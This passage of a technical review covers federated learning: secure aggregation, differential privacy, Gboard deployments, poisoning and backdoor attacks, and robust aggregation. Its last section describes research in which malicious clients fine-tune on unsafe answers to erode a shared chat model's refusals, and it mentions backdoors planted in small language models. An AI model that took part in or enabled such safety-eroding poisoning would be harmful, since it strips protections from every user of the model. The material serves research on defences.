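In a Swedish pilot project, two healthcare providers used federated learning to improve predictions of which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. According to Valadi and colleagues, the Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection reviewed the project and concluded in 2023 that the local model weights might contain sensitive information. The authority acknowledged that gradient inversion was difficult, but thought it could still expose one provider's data to the other. As a result, the project was not extended.

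Updates are hard to keep private in a federation of two. If the server takes a plain average, either participant can double the shared model and subtract its own model to recover the other's exactly. Each participant then knows as much about the other's update as an honest-but-curious server would.

The later studies do not settle whether the authority was right. The pilot used tabular data, so the reassuring results on images do not apply to it. The attack that recovered 2,048 records also used tabular data, but it relied on a malicious server, a fully connected network and one gradient per round. Estimating the risk properly would require knowing which model the hospitals used, how many local steps they took, and whether either hospital could tamper with the parameters. A Swedish government inquiry published in 2026 was more favourable to federated learning. It presented the method as a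 way to share data responsibly, provided that each project assesses its own risks.

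## What do secure aggregation and differential privacy protect, and what do they cost?

FedAvg needs only the weighted sum of the clients' updates, so the server can run it without seeing any single update. Secure aggregation gives the server only that sum. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) presents a version for phones that still works when some of them drop out.

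### Masks that cancel in the sum

Suppose clients A, B and C hold the values 5, 8 and 12 for one parameter, and arithmetic wraps around at 100, so that 106 becomes 6. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number from 0 to 99, called a mask. One client in the pair adds the mask to its value and the other subtracts it. A and B share the mask 30, A and C share 71, and B and C share 44.

| Client | True value | Masks | Value sent |
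|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | + 30 + 71 | 6 |
| B | 8 | − 30 + 44 | 22 |
| C | 12 | − 71 − 44 | 97 |

The server adds 6, 22 and 97 to get 125, which wraps around to 25. That equals 5 + 8 + 12, because every mask appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The server learns nothing from the separate messages beyond this sum, since the masks make every other set of values with the same sum equally plausible.

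A real update has millions of parameters, and two clients need a mask for each. They use a standard key exchange to agree on a short secret seed, from which both generate the same random masks, so they don't have to exchange the masks themselves.

If C drops out before sending anything, its masks no longer cancel, and the server gets 6 + 22 = 28 instead of 13. To prepare for this, every client splits its secret key into pieces at the start of the round and gives one piece to each other client. The server collects enough pieces to rebuild C's key and regenerates the masks 71 and 44. It then subtracts their sum, 115, from 28 to get −87, which wraps around to 13.

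This repair can expose C's value if C was only slow. If its 97 arrives late, the server can remove both masks and read the true value of 12. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore have each client add another mask that it shares with nobody, and split the seed for that mask into pieces too. The server may ask for the key of a client that dropped out or the private seed of one that stayed, but honest clients never reveal both for the same client.

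A cheating server could still tell half the clients that C dropped out and the other half that it stayed. To prevent this, the protocol requires pieces from more than half of the clients, or from more than two thirds if up to a third might collude with the server. It also needs an independent register of clients' identities. Without one, the server could invent every participant but one and subtract the invented values from the sum to recover the real client's value.

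The protocol adds little traffic but can take a lot of computation. With 1,024 clients and about a million 16-bit parameters, each client transfers 1.73 times as much data as it would without protection. In a test with 1,000 clients and 100,000 parameters, the server needed 5 seconds when no clients dropped out, 181 seconds when 10 per cent did, and 414 seconds when 30 per cent did. The server has to regenerate the masks that each missing client shared with all the remaining clients. *LightSecAgg* (2021) identifies this step as a major bottleneck for large groups.

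One remedy is for each client to share masks with only some of the others. *Secure Single-Server Vector Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead* does this, and each client's overhead grows far more slowly than the number of clients. Pairwise masks are still in use. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) applies them, with the same kind of dropout recovery, to recordings of brain activity.

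### What the sum still reveals

Secure aggregation prevents the server from reading individual updates. In *Two Models are Better than One*, Suliman and Leith (2022) recovered the words a user had typed, and much of their order, from updates to the next-word model in Gboard, Google's phone keyboard. Neither small batches nor noise added on the phone prevented this. Bonawitz and colleagues explain that with secure aggregation, the server can still learn that someone in the group typed a certain word, but not who.

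Sums from several rounds can also reveal individual updates. If A and B take part in one round, B and C in the next, and A and C in a third, the server can add the first and third sums, subtract the second, and halve the result to get A's update. This works only if each client sends the same update every time. For their attack, Lam and colleagues therefore had the server send out the same model in every round and assumed that clients kept training on the same data.

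*Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) describes a much simpler attack by a malicious server. In federated learning, the server can influence what honest clients put into the sum, because they compute their updates from a model it sends them. The security proofs for secure aggregation assume that it cannot. The server sends the real model to A, and sends B and C a model altered to make their updates zero. The sum is then 0 + 0 + 5, which is A's update. The attack works however many other clients take part and however good the cryptography is.

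A server can rig a model in this way by giving the ReLU neurons in the last hidden layer biases low enough to switch them all off. Training then changes only the final layer's biases. A client might notice that the model is this badly damaged. In a stealthier version from Pasquini and colleagues, the server suppresses the gradients of only a few parameters, perhaps two out of millions. The target's copy produces a gradient for those parameters only if the target's data have a property chosen by the server, such as containing a particular record.

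*On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), a survey, recommends checking that all clients received the same model, which clients could do by comparing short fingerprints of the parameters. This check would not detect a server that sends the same rigged model to everyone. When each client sends a single gradient, the sum over 100 clients with 20 records each is equivalent to the gradient of one batch of 2,000 records, and the attack on income records described earlier recovered a batch of 2,048. In that case secure aggregation would hide only which client each record came from.

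### The definition of differential privacy

Secure aggregation limits who sees the updates but not how much their sum, or the finished model, reveals. Differential privacy limits the second. It applies to algorithms that use randomness, and compares what an algorithm would output with and without one person's data. An algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data and any set O of possible outputs,

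P[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

When δ is zero, including the person's data makes any output at most e^ε times as likely. A positive δ allows a small probability that this limit fails. Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger protection.

Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that someone's data went into a model. Ignoring δ, seeing the model can raise that estimate to at most 2.7 per cent if ε is 1, and to at most 99.6 per cent if ε is 10. *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) follows a common convention that calls the first guarantee strong and the second reasonable. Taken literally, the second is very weak, but its defenders reply that the bound covers the worst possible attacker and output. Xu and Zhang also cite tests suggesting that trained models may leak less than the bound allows.

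### Private FedAvg

The private version of FedAvg, which researchers at Google and elsewhere developed in 2017 and 2018, adds two steps to each round:

1. Each client trains as usual, then clips its update to a length of at most C, as some servers do against poisoning.
2. The server adds up the m clipped updates and adds random noise from a normal (Gaussian) distribution to every parameter, with standard deviation zC. It then divides by m and applies the result to the model.

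After clipping, adding or removing one client changes the sum by at most C, so noise proportional to C can hide that client's presence. The noise multiplier z sets the strength of the protection.

Every round in which a client takes part uses up some of its privacy. To keep count, many systems use a related measure, zero-concentrated differential privacy, whose parameter ρ adds up over rounds. One noisy sum costs

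ρ = 1 / (2z²)

With z = 7, that is about 0.01 per round, or 0.04 for a client that takes part four times. A standard formula converts the total into an ε for any chosen δ:

ε = ρ + 2 · √(ρ · ln(1/δ))

For ρ = 0.04 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, ε is about 2. The server stops training when the total privacy loss reaches the privacy budget, a limit the operator sets.

Noise is a bigger problem in larger models. If each of d parameters receives noise with standard deviation σ, the total noise has a typical length of σ√d, so four times as many parameters means twice as much noise. The clipped updates stay within length C however large the model is. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used z = 7, C = 5 and 6,500 phones per round, which gives noise with a standard deviation of 7 × 5 / 6,500 = 0.0054 per parameter. This noise has a typical length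 of 8.3 over the 2.4 million parameters of the smallest keyboard model and 13.6 over the 6.4 million of the largest, while the average of the clipped updates can be no longer than 5.

Training can succeed even when the noise in one round is larger than the signal, because the signal accumulates faster. If the updates all point the same way, their sum grows 1,000-fold over 1,000 rounds, while the sum of independent noise grows only about 32-fold, the square root of 1,000.

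Xu and colleagues reduced the accumulated noise further with an algorithm called DP-FTRL, which adds noise to blocks of rounds. The total after seven rounds has one noise term for rounds 1 to 4, one for rounds 5 and 6, and one for round 7, which makes three terms instead of seven. After 1,000 rounds there are at most ten. Each update enters several overlapping blocks, which increases its privacy loss, but the reduction in noise more than makes up for this. DP-FTRL also doesn't need the server to choose clients uniformly at random, which the best guarantees for the older method require. The server cannot choose phones this way because they are not always available.

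The best way to improve privacy without losing accuracy is to have more clients. Xu and colleagues compared 500 phones at z = 0.54 with 6,500 phones at z = 7. Both settings put the same noise into the average, and the models were about equally accurate. But by the formula above, each participant's privacy loss per noisy sum is only about 1/168 as large with 6,500 phones.

### Whose data, and who adds the noise

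The definition of differential privacy does not specify what counts as one person's data. Private FedAvg counts everything a client holds. This suits phones because each usually belongs to one person, although someone with two phones gets a weaker guarantee. It is the wrong unit for hospitals because it would hide whether a whole hospital took part, and with only ten clients the average would contain 650 times as much noise as with 6,500. A hospital can instead protect single records by clipping each record's gradient and adding noise during its own training. That needs less noise, but a patient with many records gets weaker protection than a patient with one.

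Clients have to trust the server to add the central noise described above. With local noise, each client adds noise to its own update before sending it, so it doesn't have to trust anyone. However, each client must then add enough noise to hide its update alone. If 6,500 clients each add noise with standard deviation zC, the noise in their average is about 81 (√6,500) times as large as with central noise.

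Secure aggregation allows a compromise between central and local differential privacy. Each client adds a small share of the noise, with standard deviation zC/√m, and the shares add up to the amount the server would add in the central model. One share alone would hardly protect its client, but the server sees only the sum. This protection fails if many clients leave out their share, or if a malicious server isolates one client's update.

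### Google's keyboard models

Gboard is the best-documented deployment. In 2022, its next-word model for Spanish in Spain became the first production neural network trained directly on user data with an announced formal differential privacy guarantee, at ρ = 0.81, or ε = 8.9 with δ = 10⁻¹⁰. The table shows results from live tests in 2023 by Xu and colleagues. "Accuracy" is the share of predictions that matched the word the user finally entered, and "picked" is the share of suggestions that users chose. Both columns give the change from the previous model in per cent.

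| Next-word model | Previous model | Accuracy | Picked | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, Germany | Word-frequency model | +12.49 | +8.28 | 0.48 |
| Portuguese, Portugal | Word-frequency model | +7.82 | +3.99 | 1.86 |
| Spanish, Spain | Private neural network, ρ = 0.81 | +0.48 | +0.29 | 0.35 |
| English, US | Neural network without privacy | +0.11 | −0.39 | 1.31 |
| English, US, with secure aggregation | Neural network without privacy | +0.15 | −0.30 | 0.25 |
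| Portuguese, Brazil | Neural network without privacy | +0.29 | +0.18 | 0.45 |

The last three rows are the best evidence of how much privacy guarantees reduce performance, because the earlier models had no such guarantee. The reduction was close to zero, though the new models also had the advantage of being trained first on public web text by Google. The large gains in German and European Portuguese come mainly from replacing a much simpler kind of model. Portugal has the weakest guarantee because it has the fewest phones, an estimated 830,000 compared with 16.6 million in Brazil, so the same phones had to take part more often.

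Xu and Zhang report that more than 30 keyboard models had differential privacy guarantees by February 2024, with ε between 0.994 and 13.69. Getting ε below 1 took more than 12,000 phones in each of 2,000 rounds, a limit of two rounds per phone, and an improved version of DP-FTRL. Only two of the models also used secure aggregation, which Xu and colleagues had found "notably slower". For the other models, Google's servers could in principle read each phone's update before adding noise.

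*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the system Google has since put into production. Phones upload encrypted training data instead of computing updates, and sealed hardware on Google's servers does the training. Because all the data arrive before training starts, the server can schedule each phone's contributions as far apart as possible, which gives more privacy for the same noise. Daly and colleagues report faster training and better accuracy with smaller privacy budgets than before. They call this federated learning under a definition Google proposed in 2024, which requires clients to keep control of their data. The system does not meet the usual definition, which requires the data to stay on the device.

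### Why privacy gets in the way of robustness

Krum, the median, FLTrust and similar rules compare individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. *SAFELearning* (2021) points out that an attacker can then submit any parameters it likes. In the example with three clients, if C sends 62 instead of 12, the server gets 75 instead of 25 and cannot tell which client caused the difference.

Even clipping stops working as a defence under secure aggregation, because each client has to clip its own update and a malicious client can skip that step. Skipping it makes model replacement possible again, but does not weaken the privacy of honest clients, whose updates are still clipped. Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledged that their protocol does not check what clients send. They expected a server to notice absurd totals, but not to notice a client that only doubled its values.

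Noise also makes malicious updates harder to detect if clients add it themselves. Suppose honest values for a parameter have a standard deviation of 0.1, and each client adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The combined standard deviation is √(0.01 + 0.25), or about 0.51, so an attacker who stays within one standard deviation can shift its value five times as far. More noise also slows learning, which makes an attack harder to distinguish from ordinary bad results. Central noise does not interfere with detection, because the server adds it after inspecting the updates. It can also help a little against faint backdoors, as in FLAME.

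### Proofs that an update is bounded

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A client could use one to show that its hidden update is no longer than C. Bonawitz and colleagues considered this in 2017, but found that a single proof would require more resources than their entire protocol.

Later systems made such proofs more practical. In RoFL (2021), each client sends a commitment, which fixes its update without revealing it, and a proof that the committed values are within a limit. The server combines the commitments to check that the sum it receives contains exactly those updates. EIFFeL (2022) supports any public test of a single update, such as a limit on its length or a minimum similarity to a reference update. The clients jointly check one another's updates, each holding only a piece of any update, and the server adds up the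 ones that pass.

These proofs make norm clipping possible again, but attackers can still do harm within the limit, as *A Little Is Enough* shows. The proofs also check each update separately, so they cannot compare clients with each other as Krum and the median do. Nor does a valid proof verify the training data, so a client that trains on flipped labels and clips the result correctly will pass.

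### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a processor. The machine's owner cannot read its memory, and outsiders can verify which program is running inside it. A server could run a robust rule on every update inside such an area without showing any of them to the operator.

In the system that Daly and colleagues describe, a phone encrypts its data and attaches a policy that lists the programs allowed to process it. Before uploading, the phone checks that the policy appears in a public log. A key service, which itself runs in sealed hardware, then gives the decryption key only to a listed program. Outsiders can read the published program to check that it clips and adds noise. They could not verify anything the server did under Google's older system.

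The design also has to stop an operator from cheating by restarting the program. If the operator could rerun round 200 with fresh noise after that round's model had been released, they could average the two versions and remove some of the noise. The key service therefore records the latest release, and a program that crashes in round 206 can restart only from the saved states of rounds 200 to 205.

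Because the server's hardware computes the updates, a malicious phone cannot forge one and has to attack through its data. Intel's OpenFL also limits attackers by running the training in sealed hardware on the clients' machines, so that the server can check which code produced an update. Neither arrangement verifies that the data are genuine. Someone also has to read the published programs, and the protection depends on the chips being secure. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current hardware has known security limitations and that an observer may learn something from side channels, such as how long a computation takes.

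### Robust rules computed under encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers and get an encrypted result. Several schemes use it to run a robust rule on encrypted updates. They often divide the work between two servers, each holding half of the decryption key, and assume that the servers do not collude.

One of these schemes is ShieldFL, which compares each client's gradient with the previous round's combined gradient by cosine similarity. The first server adds a random mask to both and sends them to the second, which decrypts the masked values and compares them. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Scheme with Mitigating Model Poisoning Attacks* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) found that this exposes the gradients, because both gradients in a comparison get the same mask.

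Suppose the combined gradient for some parameter is 1.0, client A's gradient is 0.9 and client B's is 1.2. The first server adds a mask of 7 to both values in A's comparison and a mask of 3 to both values in B's. The second server receives 7.9 and 8.0 for A, and 4.2 and 4.0 for B. Subtracting cancels the masks and shows that A is 0.1 below the combined gradient and B is 0.2 above it. The second server can therefore calculate the difference between any two clients' gradients, and needs only one true gradient to recover the rest. Any client could provide this by passing on the combined gradient, which every client receives. Wu and colleagues cite similar leaks in two other two-server schemes, PEFL and LSFL.

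Wu and colleagues' claim that using separate masks would make the similarity come out wrong seems too strong. With masks 7 and 3, the product (0.9 + 7) × (1.0 + 3) is 31.6 instead of 0.9, but the first server has both masks and could subtract the extra 30.7 under encryption. Their solution uses a more powerful form of encryption that lets the first server multiply the encrypted gradients directly and mask only the result. It also halves the number of exchanges between the servers.

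The repaired scheme still depends on the servers not colluding, and on a separate key centre that creates all the keys. If one server is malicious, the updates stay private, but that server can falsify the comparison or the combined gradient. Wu and colleagues leave proofs of correct computation to future work. A harmful update that points in nearly the same direction as the honest ones can also pass this test as easily as it would without encryption.

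## How serious is poisoning under realistic conditions?

Proofs, sealed hardware and encrypted filters are all expensive, and an operator has to decide whether poisoning is likely enough to justify them. Researchers disagree about this. Papers on attacks that aim at general damage usually give the attacker 20 to 50 per cent of the clients and let all of them take part in every round. Critics reply that large deployments look nothing like that. (The dispute resembles the one over gradient inversion, where attacks that work in the laboratory often fail under ordinary training.)

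*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar et al., 2021) made the first systematic case for the critics. Two of the four researchers worked at Google, and their main example is Gboard, which has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25 per cent of its clients would control about 250 million phones.

### What an attacker can afford

To forge updates, an attacker has to control the phones that send them. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that a suitable phone costs about $25, so buying a quarter of Gboard's clients would cost more than $6 billion. The attacker could instead rent a network of hacked phones or compromise a popular app, but would then have to evade malware scanners and keep up with frequent changes to the training code. Someone with that much access could earn more from stolen passwords or advertising fraud. An insider at the company that makes the app might control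 10% or more of the clients, but would probably control the server as well.

The researchers classify attackers by whether they can forge updates or only supply bad data, whether they see the current model, and whether they adapt during training. This gives eight combinations, of which the researchers consider two realistic. An attacker who breaks into phones sees the model and can adapt each forged update to it, but controls at most 0.01 per cent of clients. An attacker who only feeds bad data to the normal software never sees the model and poisons the data once, before training starts, but may do so on up to 0.1 per cent of clients. For Gboard, these limits would be 100,000 and one million phones. The percentages come from surveys and discussions among experts, not counts of compromised phones.

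### General damage from a tiny share of clients

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested these attackers on handwriting (FEMNIST), photographs (CIFAR-10) and shopping records, with 1,000 to 34,000 simulated clients, of which 25 or 50 took part in each round. The tests included stronger attacks of their own. When the server used norm clipping, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, attackers within the realistic limits lowered accuracy by at most 1 percentage point. Even with 1 per cent of clients malicious, the loss stayed below 1 point in most settings.

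Clipping also takes much less computation than Multi-Krum in a large system, which may receive 5,000 updates per round. The researchers therefore question whether large deployments need the more elaborate rules. An even simpler defence against data poisoning is to stop any client from contributing more than 1,000 times the average number of examples. With this limit and 1 per cent of clients malicious, the attack had a negligible effect on FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, even under plain averaging.

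Shejwalkar and colleagues' broader claim, that plain averaging is highly robust, has weaker support. Their figures for accuracy lost on FEMNIST conflict: 2 points from bad data and 10 from forged updates in the introduction, but about 5 and 2 in the results section. They also argue that a fall from 85 per cent to between 78 and 82 would matter commercially, and a 5-point loss is in that range.

The researchers' measure of accuracy is a bigger problem. They acknowledge that under plain averaging, a single forged update stops all further learning. But they score each run by the highest accuracy the model reached in any round, which may have come before the attack. With three malicious clients among 34,000 and 50 clients selected per round, a malicious client takes part about once every 230 rounds, so the model has time to learn before an attack ruins it. The result shows that an operator who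 keeps earlier versions of the model may lose little accuracy, but not that the model can keep learning after an attack.

### Weak tests of defences

Although assuming unrealistically many attackers exaggerates the danger of poisoning, other common experimental choices make defences look more effective than they are. *On the Pitfalls of Security Evaluation of Robust Federated Learning* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 50 papers that propose defences. Nearly half tested on IID data, and almost 40 per cent tried only naive attacks such as random noise or flipped labels. About 30 per cent based most of their conclusions on MNIST alone.

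MNIST is a poor test because the task is so easy that the model withstands a lot of interference. When Khan and colleagues attacked the trimmed mean with 20 per cent of clients malicious, accuracy fell from 98.7 to 96.7 per cent on MNIST, but from 82 to 65 per cent on FEMNIST and from 82 to 50 per cent on CIFAR-10. About 40 per cent of the papers also trained with FedSGD, which learns more slowly than FedAvg and so gives the attacker more rounds to do damage. This makes an undefended model look more vulnerable than it would be in practice, and a new defence seem more urgent.

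A case study re-tested FedRecover, a method for repairing a poisoned model. The server stores old updates and uses them to estimate what honest clients would send during retraining, so the clients do less work. On MNIST, it raised a poisoned model's accuracy from 80 to 91 per cent, one point below the best achievable. On FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, it fell 11 and 19 points short. FedRecover also depends on knowing which clients to exclude. In a FEMNIST test where the server missed half the malicious clients and wrongly excluded half the honest ones, accuracy rose only from 57 to 59 per cent, compared with 82 for training on honest clients alone.

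*Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) extended the list of pitfalls to six. The additions concern the type of deployment and whether researchers measure how well the shared model performs for individual clients as well as its overall accuracy.

### The odds of being selected

*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes three mismatches between research and practice: researchers assume attackers have unrealistic powers, ignore differences between clients' data, devices and connections, and judge an attack by its success in the final round.

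An example of an unrealistic power is a guaranteed place in every round. Suppose a federation has 100 clients and the server draws 10 at random per round. Chen and colleagues ask how many clients must be malicious for at least four of them to be in a round with 99 per cent probability, and answer 71. That is correct if the server can draw the same client twice, so that each of the ten draws has an independent 71 per cent chance of picking a malicious client. A real server picks ten different clients. If M clients are malicious, the probability of drawing exactly k of them is then

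C(M, k) · C(100 − M, 10 − k) / C(100, 10)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Adding this up for k = 4 to 10 gives 98.9 per cent when M is 68 and 99.1 per cent when M is 69, so the answer is 69. The same formula gives the other figures in this table.

| Malicious clients out of 100 | Average number per round | Chance of at least one | Chance of at least four | Chance of half the round or more |
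|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 67% | 0.8% | 0.07% |
| 20 | 2 | 90% | 11% | 2.5% |
| 40 | 4 | 99.6% | 63% | 36% |
| 69 | 6.9 | Almost 100% | 99.1% | 95% |

An experiment that puts four attackers in every round of ten therefore assumes that the attacker controls far more than a small share of the clients. But 99 per cent is a strict standard, and 40 malicious clients are enough to average four per round. Chen and colleagues also calculate that an attack lasting five consecutive rounds has a 0.001 per cent chance of happening, but that is the chance that one particular client is selected five times running (0.1⁵). With ten malicious clients, the chance that at least one takes part in each of five given rounds is 0.67⁵, or about 13 per cent.

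Random selection can also help an attacker. Robust rules generally assume that most of the updates they combine are honest, and a random draw can break that assumption. With 20 malicious clients in 100, this happens in about one round in 40. To avoid this problem, Li and colleagues had every client take part in every round of the Blades benchmark.

### Backdoors when clients differ

Chen and colleagues built a test framework, TFLlib, for their experiments. It has 100 clients, of which 10 are selected at random each round, and the server uses FedAvg without a defence. Between 1 and 10 per cent of the clients are malicious. Chen and colleagues call this share realistic, but it is 10 to 1,000 times the limits that Shejwalkar and colleagues proposed.

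The comparison covers six backdoor attacks, including split triggers (DBA), rare inputs (EdgeCase), model replacement and Neurotoxin. Under "ideal" conditions, clients have IID data, equal computing power and reliable connections, except that FEMNIST keeps its natural division by writer. Under "practical" conditions, their data are uneven, weaker devices train less, and some updates never arrive. As defined, the conditions differ only in these respects, so the comparison doesn't measure how much random client selection or having fewer attackers weakens an attack. The label mix under practical conditions is only moderately uneven, and less so than in the BackFed benchmark.

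Chen and colleagues measure three things over the last tenth of training: the backdoor's average success rate, how much that rate varies between rounds, and the model's accuracy on its normal task. Suppose one backdoor succeeds 80 per cent of the time in each of four rounds, and another succeeds 20, 100, 100 and 100 per cent of the time. The second looks better if only the final round is measured. Both average 80 per cent, but the second has a standard deviation of about 35 points, and an attacker who cannot choose which version the operator releases might get the one where the backdoor succeeds only 20 per cent of the time.

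Under ideal conditions, several attacks succeeded almost every time on many datasets. The table shows what happened under practical conditions.

| Data | Model | Backdoors under practical conditions |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | ResNet18 | Several attacks still highly successful, some with large swings between rounds |
| FEMNIST handwriting | ResNet18 | Large swings between rounds for some attacks |
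| AGNews articles and IMDB film reviews | TinyBERT, a small pretrained language model | Several attacks still highly successful, the stronger ones with little loss on the normal task |
| Purchase100 shopping records | Fully connected network | DBA succeeded at one share of malicious clients, but normal accuracy collapsed there; model replacement largely failed |
| Texas100 hospital records | Fully connected network | EdgeCase still effective; DBA, model replacement and Neurotoxin much weaker |

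Having more malicious clients did not always make an attack stronger. Model replacement may have performed poorly partly because of the test's rules. The attack depends on scaling up updates, which Chen and colleagues exclude from their threat model because scaling visibly harms normal accuracy. They do not say what scaling factor, if any, they used for model replacement.

TFLlib also includes attacks that aim at general damage, but the researchers left those results out of the paper because they were incomplete. Their study therefore does not test the main conclusion of *Back to the Drawing Board*. The study shows that backdoors depend more on the data and model than tests under ideal conditions suggest, and that text and image models remain vulnerable when 1 to 10 per cent of clients are malicious. Dao and colleagues also selected clients at random, and their optimised triggers still worked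 almost every time on CIFAR-10.

### What the platforms provide

Chen and colleagues list the security features of 14 federated-learning platforms, nine from industry and five from universities. Only three are listed with robust aggregation. IBM FL has Krum, while Alibaba's FederatedScope and the academic platform Flower have Krum and Bulyan. Two of the eight platforms meant for real deployments, not just simulations, are listed with robust aggregation. All 14 platforms are listed with at least one privacy technique.

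The list records what each platform offers, not what operators run. It probably understates the protection available, because twelve of the platforms support differential privacy, and private FedAvg includes the clipping that Shejwalkar and colleagues found sufficient for large federations, as long as the server does the clipping.

The elaborate rules also reduce accuracy when nobody attacks. With 1,000 clients and non-IID CIFAR-10 data, Shejwalkar and colleagues measured 86.6 per cent accuracy for both plain averaging and norm clipping, 86.2 for Multi-Krum, 81.1 for Bulyan and 46.9 for Krum. An operator with millions of phones has good reason to prefer norm clipping.

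### Ten hospitals, or a few hundred users

If two hospitals in a federation of ten are dishonest, they make up 20 per cent of the clients in every round. The conditions that look highly unrealistic for Gboard accurately describe the threat in this case.

Shejwalkar and colleagues reply that model poisoning is impractical in such federations because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software. An attacker would have to stay inside a bank's systems throughout training, whereas stealing data takes only brief access. Their argument that such attacks are unlikely is reasonable, but they did not test what happens if one occurs. They tested only bad data supplied by the institutions' customers or patients, and found no effect even under plain averaging. The test had 50 institutions, and when the bad data were concentrated in a few of them, the many honest ones diluted the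 effect. Ten institutions would dilute it much less. Robust rules also take less computation with ten institutions, since Krum compares only 45 pairs of updates.

Small public apps are also exposed to attackers who create fake accounts. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the operator can keep out fake clients, and say that a provider with millions of fake accounts should fix that problem before using federated learning. They cite a report that Facebook shut down 5.4 billion fake accounts in 2019, which suggests how easy it can be to create accounts where registration is open. If an app has 500 real users, an attacker needs only 125 fake ones to control 20 per cent of the total. In their 2023 review, Khan and colleagues accept that very large systems such as Gboard are hard to poison, but say that attackers can effectively poison small and medium ones, for example by tampering with updates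 on the network. For an app that cannot verify its clients' devices, the shares of malicious clients assumed in attack papers are plausible.

### Backdoors with very few attackers

The reassuring results for large federations concern general damage, and planting a backdoor can take far fewer attackers. In the Reddit experiment by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, a backdoor worked half the time when only 0.01 per cent of clients were malicious, the most that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for forged updates. They also note that simple label flipping can plant a backdoor despite advanced defences, although it does no general damage even to an undefended model.

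The Reddit attack sent scaled-up updates to a server that used plain averaging, and clipping would limit such scaling. In the backdoor experiments by Chen and colleagues and the main experiments in BackFed, at least 1 per cent of clients were malicious. Neither study therefore shows whether 0.01 per cent of clients could plant a lasting backdoor in a large federation that clips every update.

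## Do poisoning attacks and robust aggregation carry over to foundation models?

Most of the experiments described so far trained small models from scratch and judged an attack by how many wrong answers the model then gave. Federations that fine-tune a large language model will probably have organisations as clients, rather than phones as in Gboard, because training an adapter for a model with 8 billion parameters took about 21 GB of graphics memory in one of the studies below. As with the hospitals discussed earlier, shares of malicious clients that seem far-fetched for phones are more plausible here.

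### The trimmed mean on a pretrained classifier

Egger, Bakshi and Bitar (2025), in *Byzantine-Resilient Zero-Order Optimization for Communication-Efficient Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, tested robust aggregation on RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019 that the clients adapted to classify short texts. Their method, CYBER-0, uses the gradient-free fine-tuning described earlier. All the clients test the same random direction z, and client i reports how much its error changes:

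gᵢ = d · (Fᵢ(w + μz) − Fᵢ(w − μz)) / 2μ

Here Fᵢ(w) is the client's average error with parameters w, d is the number of parameters, and μ is the size of the shift. The server combines the clients' numbers into a single number R, and everyone moves the model by −η · R along z.

In the fine-tuning tests, three of the twelve clients were Byzantine, and the trimmed mean averaged the middle six reports. Each client reported only one number per step, so an attacker can influence only how far the model moves in that step, along a direction the attacker did not choose. Against Krum, an attacker can hide a large change to one parameter among a million normal ones, but it cannot do so when the update is a single number.

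The table gives accuracy in per cent under four attacks, with moderately non-IID data. The tailored attack is modelled on the one by Fang and colleagues.

| Task | No attack | *A Little Is Enough* | *Fall of Empires* | Reversed sign | Tailored attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 92.9 | 93.3 | 91.7 | 91.6 | 92.1 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) | 84.3 | 80.8 | 78.4 | 76.1 | 80.0 |
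| Topic of a question (TREC) | 94.7 | 93.3 | 91.7 | 87.7 | 92.2 |

Reversing the sign, one of the crudest attacks, did the most damage on all three tasks. It lowered scores by 1.3 points on film reviews, 8.2 on sentence pairs and 7.0 on questions. *A Little Is Enough* did the least damage. That attack relies largely on small shifts in very many parameters, which may explain its small effect here.

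These accuracies, like those in *Back to the Drawing Board*, are the best each run reached in any round, so they could hide later damage. The results also include no attacked run under plain averaging, so they show that accuracy held up but not how much the trimmed mean contributed. A separate test on MNIST gives better evidence of the trimmed mean's contribution, and the rule was no weaker when clients sent less information. With ten of 40 clients malicious, it kept at least 69.9 per cent accuracy under every attack when clients sent 64 numbers per step, compared with 41.7 per cent when they sent full gradients.

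Neither of the two convergence proofs covers the fine-tuning tests, because Egger and colleagues used only one random direction per step. The first proof requires the number of directions per step to grow with the size of the model. The second adds an assumption and still requires about 960 directions for nine honest clients, 20,000 steps and 90 per cent confidence.

### Refusals as a target

Poisoning can make a chat model give answers that its developer wanted it to withhold, as well as the wrong answers it can cause in a text classifier. Ye and colleagues described such an attack in *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025). In federated instruction tuning, clients jointly train a language model on examples of requests and suitable answers. Malicious clients run the normal training software on examples that pair harmful requests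 with unsafe answers, so they don't have to forge updates. When the server averages the updates, the shared model becomes more likely to comply with harmful requests. The attack uses no trigger, so the change affects everyone who uses the model.

*Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) used the same approach to measure the damage. Ten clients with 500 examples each fine-tuned Meta's 2024 model Llama 3.1 8B. In each of 100 rounds, the server drew three clients at random, and each took ten local steps. Honest clients trained on LMSYS-Chat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, while malicious clients trained on unsafe answers from BeaverTails, a safety research dataset.

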